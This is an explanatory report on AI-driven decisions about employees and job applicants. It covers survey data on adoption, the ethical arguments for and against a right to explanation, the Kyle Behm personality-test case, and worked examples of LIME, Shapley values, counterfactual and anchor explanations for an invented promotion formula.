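# Explaining AI decisions about employees and job applicants, and whether explanations help people contest them

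## How AI is used to judge employees and applicants

People analytics is the use of data and statistical or AI models to inform decisions about employees and job applicants. Employers use it for talent decisions, which are decisions to hire, promote, train, rate, pay, discipline or dismiss someone. The person the decision is about is called the decision subject. Decision subjects often cannot find out how a model scored them, and ethicists, regulators and HR researchers have proposed that employers explain such decisions to them. An explanation might make a decision feel fairer, expose a mistake in it, help the person do better next time, or give them grounds to have it changed. It can have any one of these effects without the others.

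*People Analytics must benefit the people* (Loi, 2020) sorts HR software by the kind of question it helps answer. For staff turnover, descriptive analytics shows how many people left each department last year, and diagnostic analytics looks for the reasons. Predictive analytics estimates who will leave next, and prescriptive analytics recommends a response, such as a raise for a particular engineer. Prediction usually involves profiling or scoring. Profiling assigns a person to a group such as "reliable", while scoring places the person on a scale, for instance at 0.7 between 0 (unreliable) and 1 (fully reliable). At the time, HR products rarely made recommendations, and most displayed figures and left the judgement to people.

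According to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), employers now use AI agents to make the first cuts in hiring, scoring and rejecting CVs before a person reads them. For moves within the company, the insurer AXA has had an "online career assistant" that derives a skill profile from an employee's CV and matches it with the profiles of open positions, though it does not tell managers who is ready for promotion. Loi also lists indicators of how likely employees are to stay, which analysts build by finding out what staff value most. *Introducing a Multi-Stakeholder Perspective on Opacity, Transparency and Strategies to Reduce Opacity* (Langer and König) cites Uber as an example of continuous performance rating, because its system assigns work to drivers, sets their pay and manages their evaluation. The harshest cases in *Can HR adapt to the paradoxes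 of artificial intelligence?* (Charlwood and Guenole, 2022) are from Amazon, where AI-linked cameras that watch delivery drivers can provide evidence for discipline, and workers have been dismissed automatically.

### How common it is

For *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), SHRM, an American association of HR professionals, surveyed more than 1,700 people in HR in December 2025. Of these, 39% worked in organisations that already used AI in HR, and 27% in organisations that used it for recruiting, the most common area. The share with AI in HR was 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% among those with fewer than 100. Because large employers attract more applications, the share of applicants who encounter such a system is probably higher than the share of employers that use one. However, much of this AI is used for clerical tasks, such as extracting data from CVs, scheduling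 interviews and placing job advertisements, rather than for judging people. In Singapore, nearly half of the employers that use AI in HR use it for recruitment (Salim, 2026, *Nearly half of S’pore employers who use AI in HR do so*), compared with about seven in ten in the SHRM sample.

Companies that sell CV-writing services publish much higher numbers, but their results conflict. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* rests on a March 2026 poll of 1,000 American HR employees, 73% of whom reported using AI in hiring decisions. WICPA's summary of that poll, *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), reports that 65% said AI rejects applicants before any human review. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes a survey by the firm Resume Genius in which nearly 80% of hiring managers used AI, but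 only 6% said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. The gap between 65% and 6% is too large to attribute to sampling, and wording probably explains much of it. Another 19% in the Resume Genius survey said that AI screens out some candidates under rules set by humans, which a different questionnaire could count as automatic rejection. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often AI rejects applicants without human involvement.

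Most surveys about current employees measure algorithmic management, which is the use of software, with or without AI, to do part of a manager's work. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90% of American firms had tools to evaluate workers, compared with 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. A firm counted even if its only such tool was a performance leaderboard, which may not use AI, so the American figure doesn't measure AI adoption. Only 14% of firms across all six countries had tools that sanction poor performance.

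Surveys of workers give lower numbers. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre based on telephone interviews with 70,316 people, found that software automatically allocates the working hours of 24% of EU workers and the tasks of 21%. It also found that 9% have their computer activity monitored and their performance evaluated by an algorithm. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) analyse the interviews in full in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*. In a 2024 survey by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, only 10% said a program determines when they work, less than half the Commission's figure. The survey, reported in *A new world of work*, also found that 17% said a program monitors their performance.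 A program decided some part of the work of 26%, but only 15% of all workers both had this and knew of a clear procedure for disagreeing with it.

### From data to decision

Peter Cappelli and Prasanna Tambe, two professors at the Wharton business school, gave the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, the example of an employee who misses a promotion because an algorithm scored her at 86 and somebody else at 92. The example raises the question of how the algorithm arrived at 86.

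Someone first has to choose a target, the measurable outcome that the model predicts. Tambe points out that employers find it hard to define a good employee, especially where people work in teams. So they use a substitute, such as the rating a supervisor gives two years after a promotion. That rating is an opinion, and if supervisors have underrated part-time staff, an accurate model will underrate them too. Checking its predictions against more ratings from the same supervisors won't reveal the problem.

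Charlwood and Guenole describe a study by Van den Broek and colleagues, who observed the development of a tool for hiring graduates at a multinational company. The developers knew little about hiring and tried to exclude the company's own experts, preferring to rely on the data. The experts successfully resisted. They argued that without knowledge of the jobs, nobody could determine which aspects of performance the tool should predict, and it would select people on characteristics that had no causal effect on their work.

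The developers then fit the model to records of past employees, which contain little data. An employer may have one data point per employee on pay or departure, whereas an advertiser can collect millions of clicks. Performance and hiring data are often in separate databases, and Cappelli says that companies tend to discard what they knew about an applicant once they have hired the person. Employers also do not usually learn how the people they rejected would have performed. According to Cappelli, those who did well in the past were largely white men, and a model built on their records will favour applicants who resemble them. Deleting gender from the data does not solve this problem, because other entries, such as college courses, correlate with gender.

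Some people are unlike anyone in the data used to train an AI system. Charlwood and Guenole give the example of a candidate with a speech impediment, whom an automated video interview system cannot classify properly if its training data included no similar cases. Purchased models pose another problem because vendors have usually built them with data about other employers' staff. Cappelli advises employers to test any purchased model on their own data first.

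Cappelli says that a generation ago, a candidate might have received separate scores on five tests, and the hiring manager could defend a choice by noting that the winner did well on three of them. A model combines those five results with all the other available data, including commuting distance, into one number. Cappelli concedes that this number may well predict better, but it is much harder to break down into its parts and may be less exact than it looks. If the model's forecasts commonly miss by ten points, a lead of six is weak evidence that the higher scorer would do the job better.

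The employer also has to decide what score is good enough. A higher cutoff rejects more people who would have done well, and a lower one admits more who will do badly. Moving the cutoff can also change how groups compare. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 35 women clear the cutoff. The women's selection rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact, which is a marked difference between groups in who gets the opportunity. Charlwood and Guenole stress that adverse impact is distinct from bias in the psychologist's sense, which exists when a system measures or predicts differently for different groups. A system can show either without the other, so a rejected woman cannot tell from the 70% figure whether her own score was wrong.

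A manager often has to sign off on the system's output. Langer and König write that managers who trust a system too little can ignore it, which makes it redundant, while those who trust it too much can stop supervising it. The second failure matters more for the employee or applicant, because a manager who merely passes on the score adds no judgement. Many managers are poorly placed to supervise these systems. The OECD found that, among managers who use algorithmic management tools, 27% reported being unable to follow the logic of the tools' decisions, and 28% reported unclear accountability when a decision is wrong. Cappelli gives the example of an employee whom scheduling software assigns to work two Saturdays in a row. Her supervisor did not draw up the rota, cannot explain it, and can no longer promise to make it up to her the next week.

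### Sources of opacity

A system is opaque when a person cannot find out or understand how it reached its output. Following earlier work, the psychologists Langer and König attribute opacity to the system itself, lack of expertise, and deliberate choice. The deliberate choice may be to keep the system's workings a trade secret or not to disclose its use.

Technical complexity is the most familiar reason these systems are hard to understand. When AI assesses a video interview, every word, frame and second of sound can become an input. One subsystem condenses these inputs into features that may no longer have a plain meaning, and another relates the features to suitability for the job. If the second subsystem is a neural network, its developers set up the structure, but training produces the rules by adjusting numerical weights. Even a developer who inspects the weights will not find reasons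 in a form that people use.

Even a simple system can be just as opaque to people without the relevant expertise. A statistician can easily understand a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, but an HR manager or an applicant may not understand it at all.

With trade secrecy, someone understands how the system works but chooses not to disclose it. Vendors want to keep competitors from copying their methods, and employers fear that applicants or workers will adapt their behaviour to the formula. Some employers also withhold information because this helps them control their staff.

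People cannot ask how a system works if they do not know it is being used. In a survey by UNI Europa, a European federation of service-sector unions, 34% of respondents did not know whether their workplace used algorithmic management tools (*Algorithmic management*). Most respondents worked in information technology and telecommunications, so the result does not generalize to all workers, but workers in these sectors are probably not the least informed.

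Langer and König propose technical methods for opacity caused by complexity, training for opacity caused by lack of expertise, and regulation for deliberate opacity. They warn that these remedies depend on one another. A chart of the most influential inputs is useless to someone who cannot interpret it, and an employer can design an explanation tool that discloses only some of the factors behind a decision.

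### Who wants transparency

Applicants and employees want to know whether a decision was fair, which is hard to judge when the system is opaque. An applicant may deal with an employer only once, while an employee lives with the system's schedules, ratings and tasks every day and can lose a sense of control over the work. Opacity occasionally benefits workers. Langer and König note that some workers exploit quirks in a system that its owners do not know about, and that some gig workers prefer an opaque algorithm to a human boss because they feel more autonomous.

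Managers who work with the scores need to understand them well enough to know when to rely on them and to answer questions from the people they manage. They also want to work fast, and too much detail slows them down. Vendors and the executives who buy from them have the most mixed interests. They must satisfy the law and win acceptance, but an explanation that helps a manager use a score properly could also show an applicant how to inflate it. The vendor's developers want to see inside the system so they can repair and update it. Much of the technical work on explanations has served developers, which is one reason to doubt that the resulting explanations suit a rejected applicant.

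Langer and König use "regulators" to include works councils and lawyers as well as policymakers. Regulators want to check systems for discrimination and establish who is responsible. They may also want to protect intellectual property. An independent auditor can serve both aims by inspecting the system in confidence. This may protect applicants as a group, but it tells individual applicants nothing new.

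### Terms for explanations and fairness

Writers on the subject use the terms transparency, interpretability and explainability loosely. In this report, transparency means openness about a system, including the fact that an employer uses it, what data go in and how it works. Interpretability is how well a person can follow the model itself, as with a short list of weighted criteria. Explainability is how well a system and its operator can give understandable reasons for an output. A system can be explainable without being interpretable, because developers can attach a separate method that produces reasons for the output of a model nobody can follow. Publishing all of a system's code makes it more transparent but may explain nothing to most staff.

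A global explanation describes how a system works in general, for example that it weighs sales results, training and length of service. A local explanation describes why the system gave one person a particular output. The employee who scored 86 could understand the global explanation and still not know why she scored lower than the colleague who got 92.

Organisational psychologists divide an employee or applicant's judgement of how fairly she was treated into four dimensions. Distributive justice concerns the outcome, such as whether the right person got the promotion given what each had contributed. Procedural justice concerns how the employer reached that outcome, including whether the procedure was consistent, accurate and free of bias, and whether she could put her side or appeal. Interpersonal justice concerns whether she was treated with respect and dignity. Informational justice concerns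 how adequate and truthful she finds the explanations she received.

Langer and König expect opacity to harm informational justice most directly, and thereby to worsen people's view of the procedure and the outcome. They add that less information sometimes makes a better impression than more. Researchers usually measure all four dimensions of justice by asking people what they think. The employee may rate her employer highly for explaining her score of 86 courteously and in detail, even if the score is based on another person's sales figures, and poorly for curtly refusing to explain a score that was correct.

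## Why explanations are proposed as an ethical safeguard

An employer might explain the score of 86 so that the employee can plan her next move or challenge the score. It might also explain it because it owes her reasons, because explanations reveal errors, or because staff accept a system more readily once they understand it.

### Self-advocacy

An influential argument starts from what people need to look after their own interests. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the example of Washington, D.C., which set out to improve its schools in 2009. The city adopted a model to identify poorly performing teachers, then dismissed some of them. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to explain their results. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher there, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

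What the teachers lacked, in Vredenburgh's term, was informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to have a say in the rules, to plan around them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Planning depends on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend two years earning a qualification if the employer may overlook it and nobody can correct the error. For employers, the argument runs as follows:

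1. Employers have authority over applicants and staff, and control things that people cannot easily do without, such as an income.
2. Authority of this kind is fair and legitimate only if the people under it can plan around its rules and get mistakes corrected.
3. People can do neither if they cannot find out what the rules are or why they apply.
4. Explanations protect these abilities better than other information does, at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
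5. Employers therefore owe people explanations.

Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation describes what generally brings about the result the employer wants, so that people know what to work on. A normative explanation gives the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. For the employee who scored 86, the causal explanation might be that people who have already run a project tend to do well after promotion. For the normative explanation, the company might say that it ranks candidates by the rating it expects a supervisor to give them in two years, and give its reasons for trusting those ratings. Neither explanation shows how the model produced the score. Vredenburgh thinks high-level descriptions of the rules are usually enough and that highly personalised explanations would cost too much.

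The argument is also weaker for hiring than for dismissal. Vredenburgh takes no position on how many labour-market decisions require an explanation, and considers one employer's decision on one application less important than a credit decision. She also accepts more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits than when it imposes harms.

### The case of Kyle Behm

Vredenburgh applies the argument to the case of Kyle Behm, an American engineering student. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Are workplace personality tests fair?* (2014), Behm applied online in 2012 for hourly jobs at seven companies, including the supermarket chain Kroger and the pet shop chain PetSmart. He had done similar work before, but all seven turned him down. Kroger's test at the time had about 80 personality questions, such as whether applicants agreed that they were always cheerful. A Kroger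 employee told Behm that he had scored "red", which meant he might ignore customers if he felt upset or angry. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier and had not mentioned it to Kroger.

Kyle Behm's father Roland, a retired lawyer, contacted the companies. Most denied fault but suggested they could find Kyle a job if he agreed not to take legal action. The Behms instead filed charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles complaints of job discrimination. The EEOC added the complaints against Kroger and PetSmart to an investigation of personality tests already under way.

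Behm never received an explanation, but his father, Roland, used a piece of evidence, the word "red", to file a complaint. In reply to the objection that explanations are therefore unnecessary, Vredenburgh argues that most applicants with the same evidence would have done nothing, because their fathers are not lawyers. Roland was unusually well placed even among lawyers. ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* found him listed as a principal of a group that challenges such tests, though it does not say when he joined. Non-experts also often cannot see what is wrong with a criterion. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score is unlikely to know that employers treat credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that they are a doubtful sign of it.

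This reply shows that most people need more than a bare piece of evidence to contest a decision. An explanation might not be enough either, since Roland Behm used legal knowledge that no explanation from Kroger would have contained.

To build a case, Behm first needed to know that the test had decided the matter. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, express this as a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the outcome. He would have got an interview if his test score had been better. If this was false, because the company would have turned him down anyway, he could hardly say that it rejected him because of the test. If it was true, he would still have had to show that his illness had lowered his score, and that the illness had too little bearing on the job to justify rejecting him. Another applicant might receive the same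 explanation and be unable to show the second point, because poor mental health had affected their work in earlier jobs.

Behm said that his disorder had never been an issue at work and that his references would have confirmed this. A law review article, *Pre-Employment Personality Tests, Algorithmic Bias, and the Americans with Disabilities Act*, notes that, in general, a low score on a personality test does not necessarily mean that someone cannot do the essential parts of a job. Finding out whether a "red" score predicted neglect of customers would have required validity studies, which check whether a test measures or predicts what its makers claim. At the time, Kronos, which administered the tests for Kroger and PetSmart, was opposing the EEOC's attempt in a lawsuit to obtain its internal validity studies. Even a full normative explanation from Kroger would have been Kroger's own defence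 of the test, and Behm could not have checked it without such studies.

Vredenburgh thinks personalised explanations matter less where institutions use a variety of criteria, as when banks use several credit-scoring models. But if many employers buy the same test, an applicant who fails it at one will probably fail it at the others, so each rejection is more serious than it looks on its own.

### Respect

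An employee might think her employer owes her an explanation of her score even if she can neither improve it nor challenge it. She can understand reasons and respond to them, and her score, unlike the result of a lottery, is a judgement of her ability and effort. An employer that imposes the consequences of that judgement without giving its reasons treats her as an object to sort.

*Lost in Translation*, by Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, expresses part of this idea in saying that giving someone reasons acknowledges her human agency, as well as serving due process. *What we informationally owe each other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, similarly treats access to information about algorithmic systems as a question of what people owe one another. On this view the explanation has to be honest, and a kind but invented account of the 86 would be disrespectful even if it left the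 employee content.

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, objects that an automated system has no reasons to give, so asking it for them is like asking a cloud why it rained. But the employer has reasons, because people chose to predict supervisors' ratings and decided what score was good enough. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect the reasons of the company that uses it, but adds that companies usually keep those reasons hidden. A duty to explain could remedy that secrecy.

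Applicants seem to want reasons. The respondents in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) strongly wanted explanations, yet 44% would not have paid anything for one. The researchers suggest that people find it repugnant to put a price on an explanation, which would make sense if they think the employer owes them one. But some may have doubted that the explanation would be worth paying for.

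### Accountability

The accountability argument concerns the quality of decisions in general. Models make mistakes and can discriminate, and people can correct only the faults they detect. An explanation identifies the factors behind a decision, which helps people find and correct faults. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Taylor discusses, makes a political version of the argument, in which those who authorise the use of power must be able to determine whether its use is legitimate, and need explanations to do so when the systems are automated.

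For example, Vredenburgh describes how the Australian government's system for detecting welfare debts spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Seasonal workers therefore appeared to have earned money in periods when they had earned little or nothing, and many received mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their notices without an explanation of their own case, because the fault was in a rule that anyone could follow. A promotion model that has learned from supervisors' unfair ratings of part-time staff has no such visible flaw, and a description of how it weighs its inputs could look sensible.

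An explanation's level of detail also matters. Taylor imagines a lender that refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. That explanation may be true but not show whether loan history counts because it indicates responsible borrowing or because it correlates with wealth. The second reason would be less fair.

Other people can use this kind of information without the applicant receiving it or having to contest anything. Xerox had data showing that customer-service staff with short commutes were likely to stay longer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xerox's managers stopped looking at commuting time because it could disadvantage applicants from minority neighbourhoods. Accountability gives an employer a strong reason to ensure that someone competent understands the model, but a weaker reason to explain each decision to the person it affects.

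### Acceptance

Employers also have their own reason to explain their scoring systems. A system is worth buying only if managers use it and staff do not resist it. People distrust scores they cannot understand, and explanations increase their trust.

The claim about trust needs to be tested in experiments. Even if it is correct, the argument gives an employer a business reason to explain its decisions rather than a duty to do so. It also gives the employer no reason to prefer a true explanation to a false one that reassures people equally well, except the risk of being found out.

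Work on the ethics of people analytics tends to emphasise accountability and acceptance. Loi interviewed five trade-union representatives and analysed 20 sets of AI guidelines from organisations including Deutsche Telekom and the international union federation UNI Global Union. The resulting framework covers knowing, communicating, owning and improving the data, the algorithm and its effects on people. Loi calls for developers with the technical competence to understand HR tools, careful monitoring of how the tools affect employees, and adequate transparency from management. An employer could do most of this without explaining individual decisions to the employees they affect. Langer and König are closer to the acceptance argument, since they are interested in how fairly people feel treated and what each party needs from a system. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco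 and Véliz reject self-advocacy as a sufficient basis for a general right to explanation. They argue that when employers and other organisations do owe a full explanation, the duty comes from legality, fairness and trust.

### Objections to a right to explanation

Human managers often cannot say exactly why one candidate impressed them more than another. Ethicists who demand more of software may be applying a double standard, a problem Zerilli and colleagues discussed in 2019. Huang and Grote report critics' concern that such a standard would have undesirable consequences for how institutions work. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) also see no justification for demanding more of certain automated decisions than of comparable matters in science policy.

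Vredenburgh's right, however, applies to human bureaucracies as well as algorithms. She thinks software should meet a standard at least as strict as the one for people, since techniques for explaining its output already exist and are cheap. Applying the right to both removes the inconsistency but adds to employers' burden, because they would also have to explain their managers' decisions.

Taylor doubts that institutions can meet such a demand. With complex models, it may be impossible to identify which factors made the difference to a decision. Even where it is possible, institutions would have to accept far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. Taylor would rather judge systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, whatever the explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg are similarly critical of the most popular versions of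 the right, which they consider superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or a poor way to secure what people want from it.

The reply is that employers can keep a complex model for making decisions and explain it with simpler rules that approximate it. Vredenburgh acknowledges that if these rules are inaccurate, they can give people an illusion of understanding and leave more room for unfair decisions. Where the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms, she would prohibit opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply. This prohibition would plausibly cover dismissal, but it would still allow abstract explanations for much of hiring.

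Checking outcomes is valuable but not enough because, as Huang and Grote point out, a model can perform similarly across groups and still discriminate against one individual. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation. It is hard to know how rare they are in hiring, since applicants who receive no explanation seldom find out that the decision about them was unjustified.

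Another objection is that laypeople usually lack the statistical literacy and knowledge of the field needed to interpret an algorithmic explanation. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo made this argument in 2025 and proposed a medical model, in which independent institutions establish that a system is safe.

Vredenburgh answers the objection by proposing free expert help. When Indiana automated welfare decisions, people received notices of a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. Union representatives already do similar work for employees. An adviser who sees many cases can also spot a pattern that no single applicant could, such as repeated rejections of people with the same disability. Grote, who co-wrote the objection, partly supports this answer in the paper with Huang, which recommends caseworkers and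 would let people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions.

These proposals are based on the view that a written explanation is often of little use by itself, which accepts much of the objection. Vredenburgh suggests that states and companies may have to pay for them, and considers the cost tolerable because one adviser's knowledge of an institution serves many people. But an employer has little incentive to fund advisers who will help people challenge it, and applicants usually have no union to represent them at a company that has not hired them.

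Some critics accept that explanations matter but doubt that self-advocacy can support a right to them. According to Huang and Grote, these critics include Grant, Behrends and Basl, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, and the philosopher Dishaw, all of whom look for a more basic foundation. Dishaw holds that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision, a demand close to the argument from respect.

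Cordasco and Véliz object on different grounds. An explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. But in some decisions nobody can state the criteria in advance, and the decision-maker has to discover them. A panel choosing the head of a new department might realise what the job needs only while comparing the candidates. If it had to give reasons that outsiders could verify, it would probably favour qualities that are easy to document, and make a worse choice. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI systems. Their objection is much weaker for the jobs Behm wanted, where the work was familiar and the employer had already fixed its criteria in a test. It also applies mainly to "thick" explanations, and Vredenburgh's high-level rules are less demanding.

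### When acceptance conflicts with challenge

When a decision about an employee is correct, much the same explanation would help her advocate for herself and encourage her to accept the decision. When the decision is wrong, she needs information that will lead her to object, but the employer writes the explanation, and an employer that wants acceptance would rather she did not object.

An employer can use a true explanation to discourage an applicant from contesting a decision. Huang and Grote take up Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's warning about "explanation hacking", in which a decision-maker selects from several true explanations the one that suits its own interests. For example, it might be true that Behm would have got a job with a better personality score, and also true that he would have got it with more work experience. The first explanation gives him a reason to ask whether the test discriminates,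 while the second gives him advice for his next application and may lead him to conclude that the rejection was his own fault.

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, use the term "transparency fallacy" for the belief that information about a system's logic amounts to a remedy. They argue that individual rights in privacy law have long placed an unreasonable burden on the average person, and that other measures, such as impact assessments and agencies that act on users' behalf, deserve more attention.

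The conflict also makes an employer's complaint figures hard to interpret. If complaints fall after the employer begins to explain its scores, employees may have understood that their scores were right, or those with wrong scores may have stopped objecting. The employer can tell which happened only by checking whether the scores were right.

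## What counts as an explanation

An employer that agrees to explain a decision still has to choose what to explain. It could disclose that it used AI, describe how the system works in general, explain one person's score, or give its reasons for building the system. Someone given one of these explanations in full may still know nothing about the others.

### An invented promotion case

The following case is invented, with a formula simple enough to check by hand. A company calculates a promotion score for each employee:

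Score = 20 + 8 × rating + 2 × years in role + 3 × projects − 1 × days absent

The rating comes from the employee's supervisor and runs from 1 to 5. The company promotes anyone who scores 70 or more. One employee has a rating of 4, three years in her role, four completed projects and six days of absence. She scores 20 + 32 + 6 + 12 − 6 = 64, so she isn't promoted. The average employee scores 69 and wouldn't be promoted either.

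| Input | Points per unit | Her record | Average employee | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 8 | 4 | 3.5 | +4 |
| Years in role | 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Projects | 3 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Days absent | −1 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Score | | 64 | 69 | −5 |

Real systems are usually far more complex, but with a small formula the reader can see what each explanation leaves out.

### Notice and global explanations

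The least an employer can do is tell people that it used AI. It might write, "We used an automated score when deciding on promotions." An employee would then know that there is a score to ask about, but not what her score was, what went into it, or whether it decided the outcome or a manager only glanced at it.

A global explanation describes how the system treats everyone. The company might write, "The score rises with your rating, your time in the role and the projects you complete, and falls with days of absence. You need 70." The company could publish this once for all staff. Such an explanation resembles the high-level rules that Vredenburgh considers usually sufficient. The employee could plan around it because she would know that projects help, but she couldn't tell whether one more project would make up for three days of absence.

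### Feature attribution

A feature attribution is a local explanation that assigns each input, or feature, a share of one person's score. Each share shows how much that input counted for or against her.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the system's outputs and not its inner workings. For the employee, it would go as follows:

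1. Software generates many fictitious employees whose records differ somewhat from hers.
2. The promotion system scores each of them.
3. The software fits a simple linear formula to these scores, giving more weight to the fictitious employees who most resemble her. It keeps only a few inputs so that people can read the result.
4. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation. Inputs with large coefficients count as important for her score.

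The company's formula is linear, so LIME would recover the weights 8, 2, 3 and −1 if it kept all four inputs in their original units. The employee would learn that raising her rating by one would add eight points to her score, but not that her rating is above average. If the analyst limited the explanation to two inputs, it might omit absences, even though they lowered her score by six points.

For a complex system, the fitted formula is an approximation that depends on which fictitious employees the software generated, so a second run could rank the inputs differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's results. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help people decide whether to trust a prediction, choose between models and improve a bad one, none of which an employee who has just missed a promotion is trying to do.

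Shapley values, the other common form of attribution, come from game theory. They divide what a team earns among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is already in the team. To explain a score, analysts treat the inputs as the members. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

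Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of inputs that excludes $i$. In the promotion case, $v(S)$ is the score of someone who has the employee's values for the inputs in $S$ and average values for the rest. The difference at the end is the change in the score when her value for input $i$ replaces the average one. The fraction weights these differences so that the sum is their average over every possible order of replacing the average values with hers (24 orders for four inputs).

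The calculation starts with the average employee's 69 points and replaces the average values with hers one at a time. In one order, her rating raises the score to 73, then her years in the role lower it to 71, her projects to 68 and her absences to 64. These changes are +4, −2, −3 and −4, as in the table. Each input changes the score by the same amount in any order, because its effect in this formula doesn't depend on the other inputs.

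The averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose the company also gave a six-point bonus to anyone with a rating of at least 4 and at most two days of absence. The employee does not qualify, so she still scores 64. If the calculation substitutes her rating first, her rating adds 10 points, including the bonus, and her absences then subtract 10 because they remove it. If it substitutes her absences first, they subtract 4 points and her rating then adds 4. The Shapley values average these figures, giving +7 for her rating and −7 for her absences, so the value for her rating includes three points from a bonus she did not receive.

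Under the original formula, the company could write, "Compared with the average employee, you gained 4 points for your rating and lost 2 for time in the role, 3 for projects and 4 for absences." This accounts for the whole difference between her score of 64 and the average of 69. However, the 3-point loss for projects does not show that the system counted four of them, so she wouldn't notice if it had missed some. She also cannot tell what would have earned her the promotion. Absences lost her the most points, but with the average two days she would still have missed the promotion, with a score of 68.

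The figures also depend on whom the company compares her with. Suppose it uses the average promoted employee, who has a rating of 4.5, five years in the role, six projects and one day of absence, and scores 83. The attribution for her rating then changes from +4 to −4, although her rating and the formula stay the same. An employer can therefore present the same rating as a strength or a weakness without stating anything false.

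### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations answer the question of what would have changed the outcome. Durak, in *Unlocking HR potential*, a blog post for the University of Amsterdam, defines counterfactuals as the smallest changes to a person's data that would be enough to alter the model's output. In outline, a computer finds them by solving

$$\min_{x'} \sum_j \frac{|x'_j - x_j|}{s_j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 70$$

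where $x$ is the employee's record, $x'$ is an altered record, $f$ is the scoring formula, and $s_j$ is how much employees typically differ on input $j$. The sum measures how far the altered record is from the real one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed such explanations in 2017, replaced the strict condition with a penalty for missing the target, which the software increases until the altered record comes close enough.

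The employee was six points short. Two more projects or no absences would have brought her to exactly 70, and a rating of 5 would have brought her to 72. The software reports the smallest of these changes, and which one is smallest depends on the scale. Suppose employees typically differ by two projects, three days of absence and half a rating point. Dividing each change by the typical difference gives a distance of 1 for two more projects, and 2 for either six fewer days of absence or one more rating point, so the software reports the projects. If the analyst counts raw units instead, the distances are 2, 6 and 1, and the software reports the rating. The choice of scale therefore determines whether the company advises her to take on more work or to impress her supervisor.

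With the first setting, the company would write, "We would have promoted you if you had completed two more projects." She would not learn about the other ways to reach 70, or that absences counted. If the company wrote "six projects instead of four", she could check whether four was correct against her own records.

Counterfactuals are well suited to recourse, which means using information to change something about oneself and get a better decision next time. Contesting a decision means demanding that the employer review, correct or reverse it because it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, add that a person who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct and wants to change both the decision and the fact behind it. A rejected borrower, for instance, should end up both getting the loan and repaying it.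 By that standard, advice to complete two more projects may not be good recourse. The projects would raise the employee's score, but the counterfactual gives no evidence that they would make her better at the higher job.

### Rules that state a sufficient condition

The researchers who introduced LIME later developed Anchors, a method for finding which facts about a person were enough to settle the outcome. An anchor is an if-then rule that applies to the person and leads to the same outcome almost every time, whatever her other inputs are. The analyst sets the threshold, for example 95% of the cases the rule covers. Among the rules that meet it, the software looks for one that covers many cases.

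The company might write, "We do not promote people who have a rating of 4 or lower, no more than three years in the role and no more than four projects." The only exception to this rule is someone with a rating of exactly 4, exactly three years in the role, exactly four projects and no absences, who scores 70. If such people make up less than 5% of those the rule covers, the rule passes.

The employee has exactly the rating, time in the role and number of projects that the rule describes. Without her six days of absence, she would have been promoted as an exception to the rule. The rule is reliable for the people it covers as a group, but it misleads her because it leaves out absences, and she could reasonably conclude that hers made no difference.

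### Comparison with the successful candidate

A candidate who is turned down may want to know what advantages the successful candidate had. Suppose the company promoted a colleague with a rating of 4, five years in the role, five projects and one day of absence, who scored 76. It could write, "The colleague we promoted had two more years in the role, one more project and five fewer days of absence." The employee would learn how she compared on every input. But she might think she had to close the full 12-point gap, when six more points would have been enough. The company would also disclose her colleague's absences to her.

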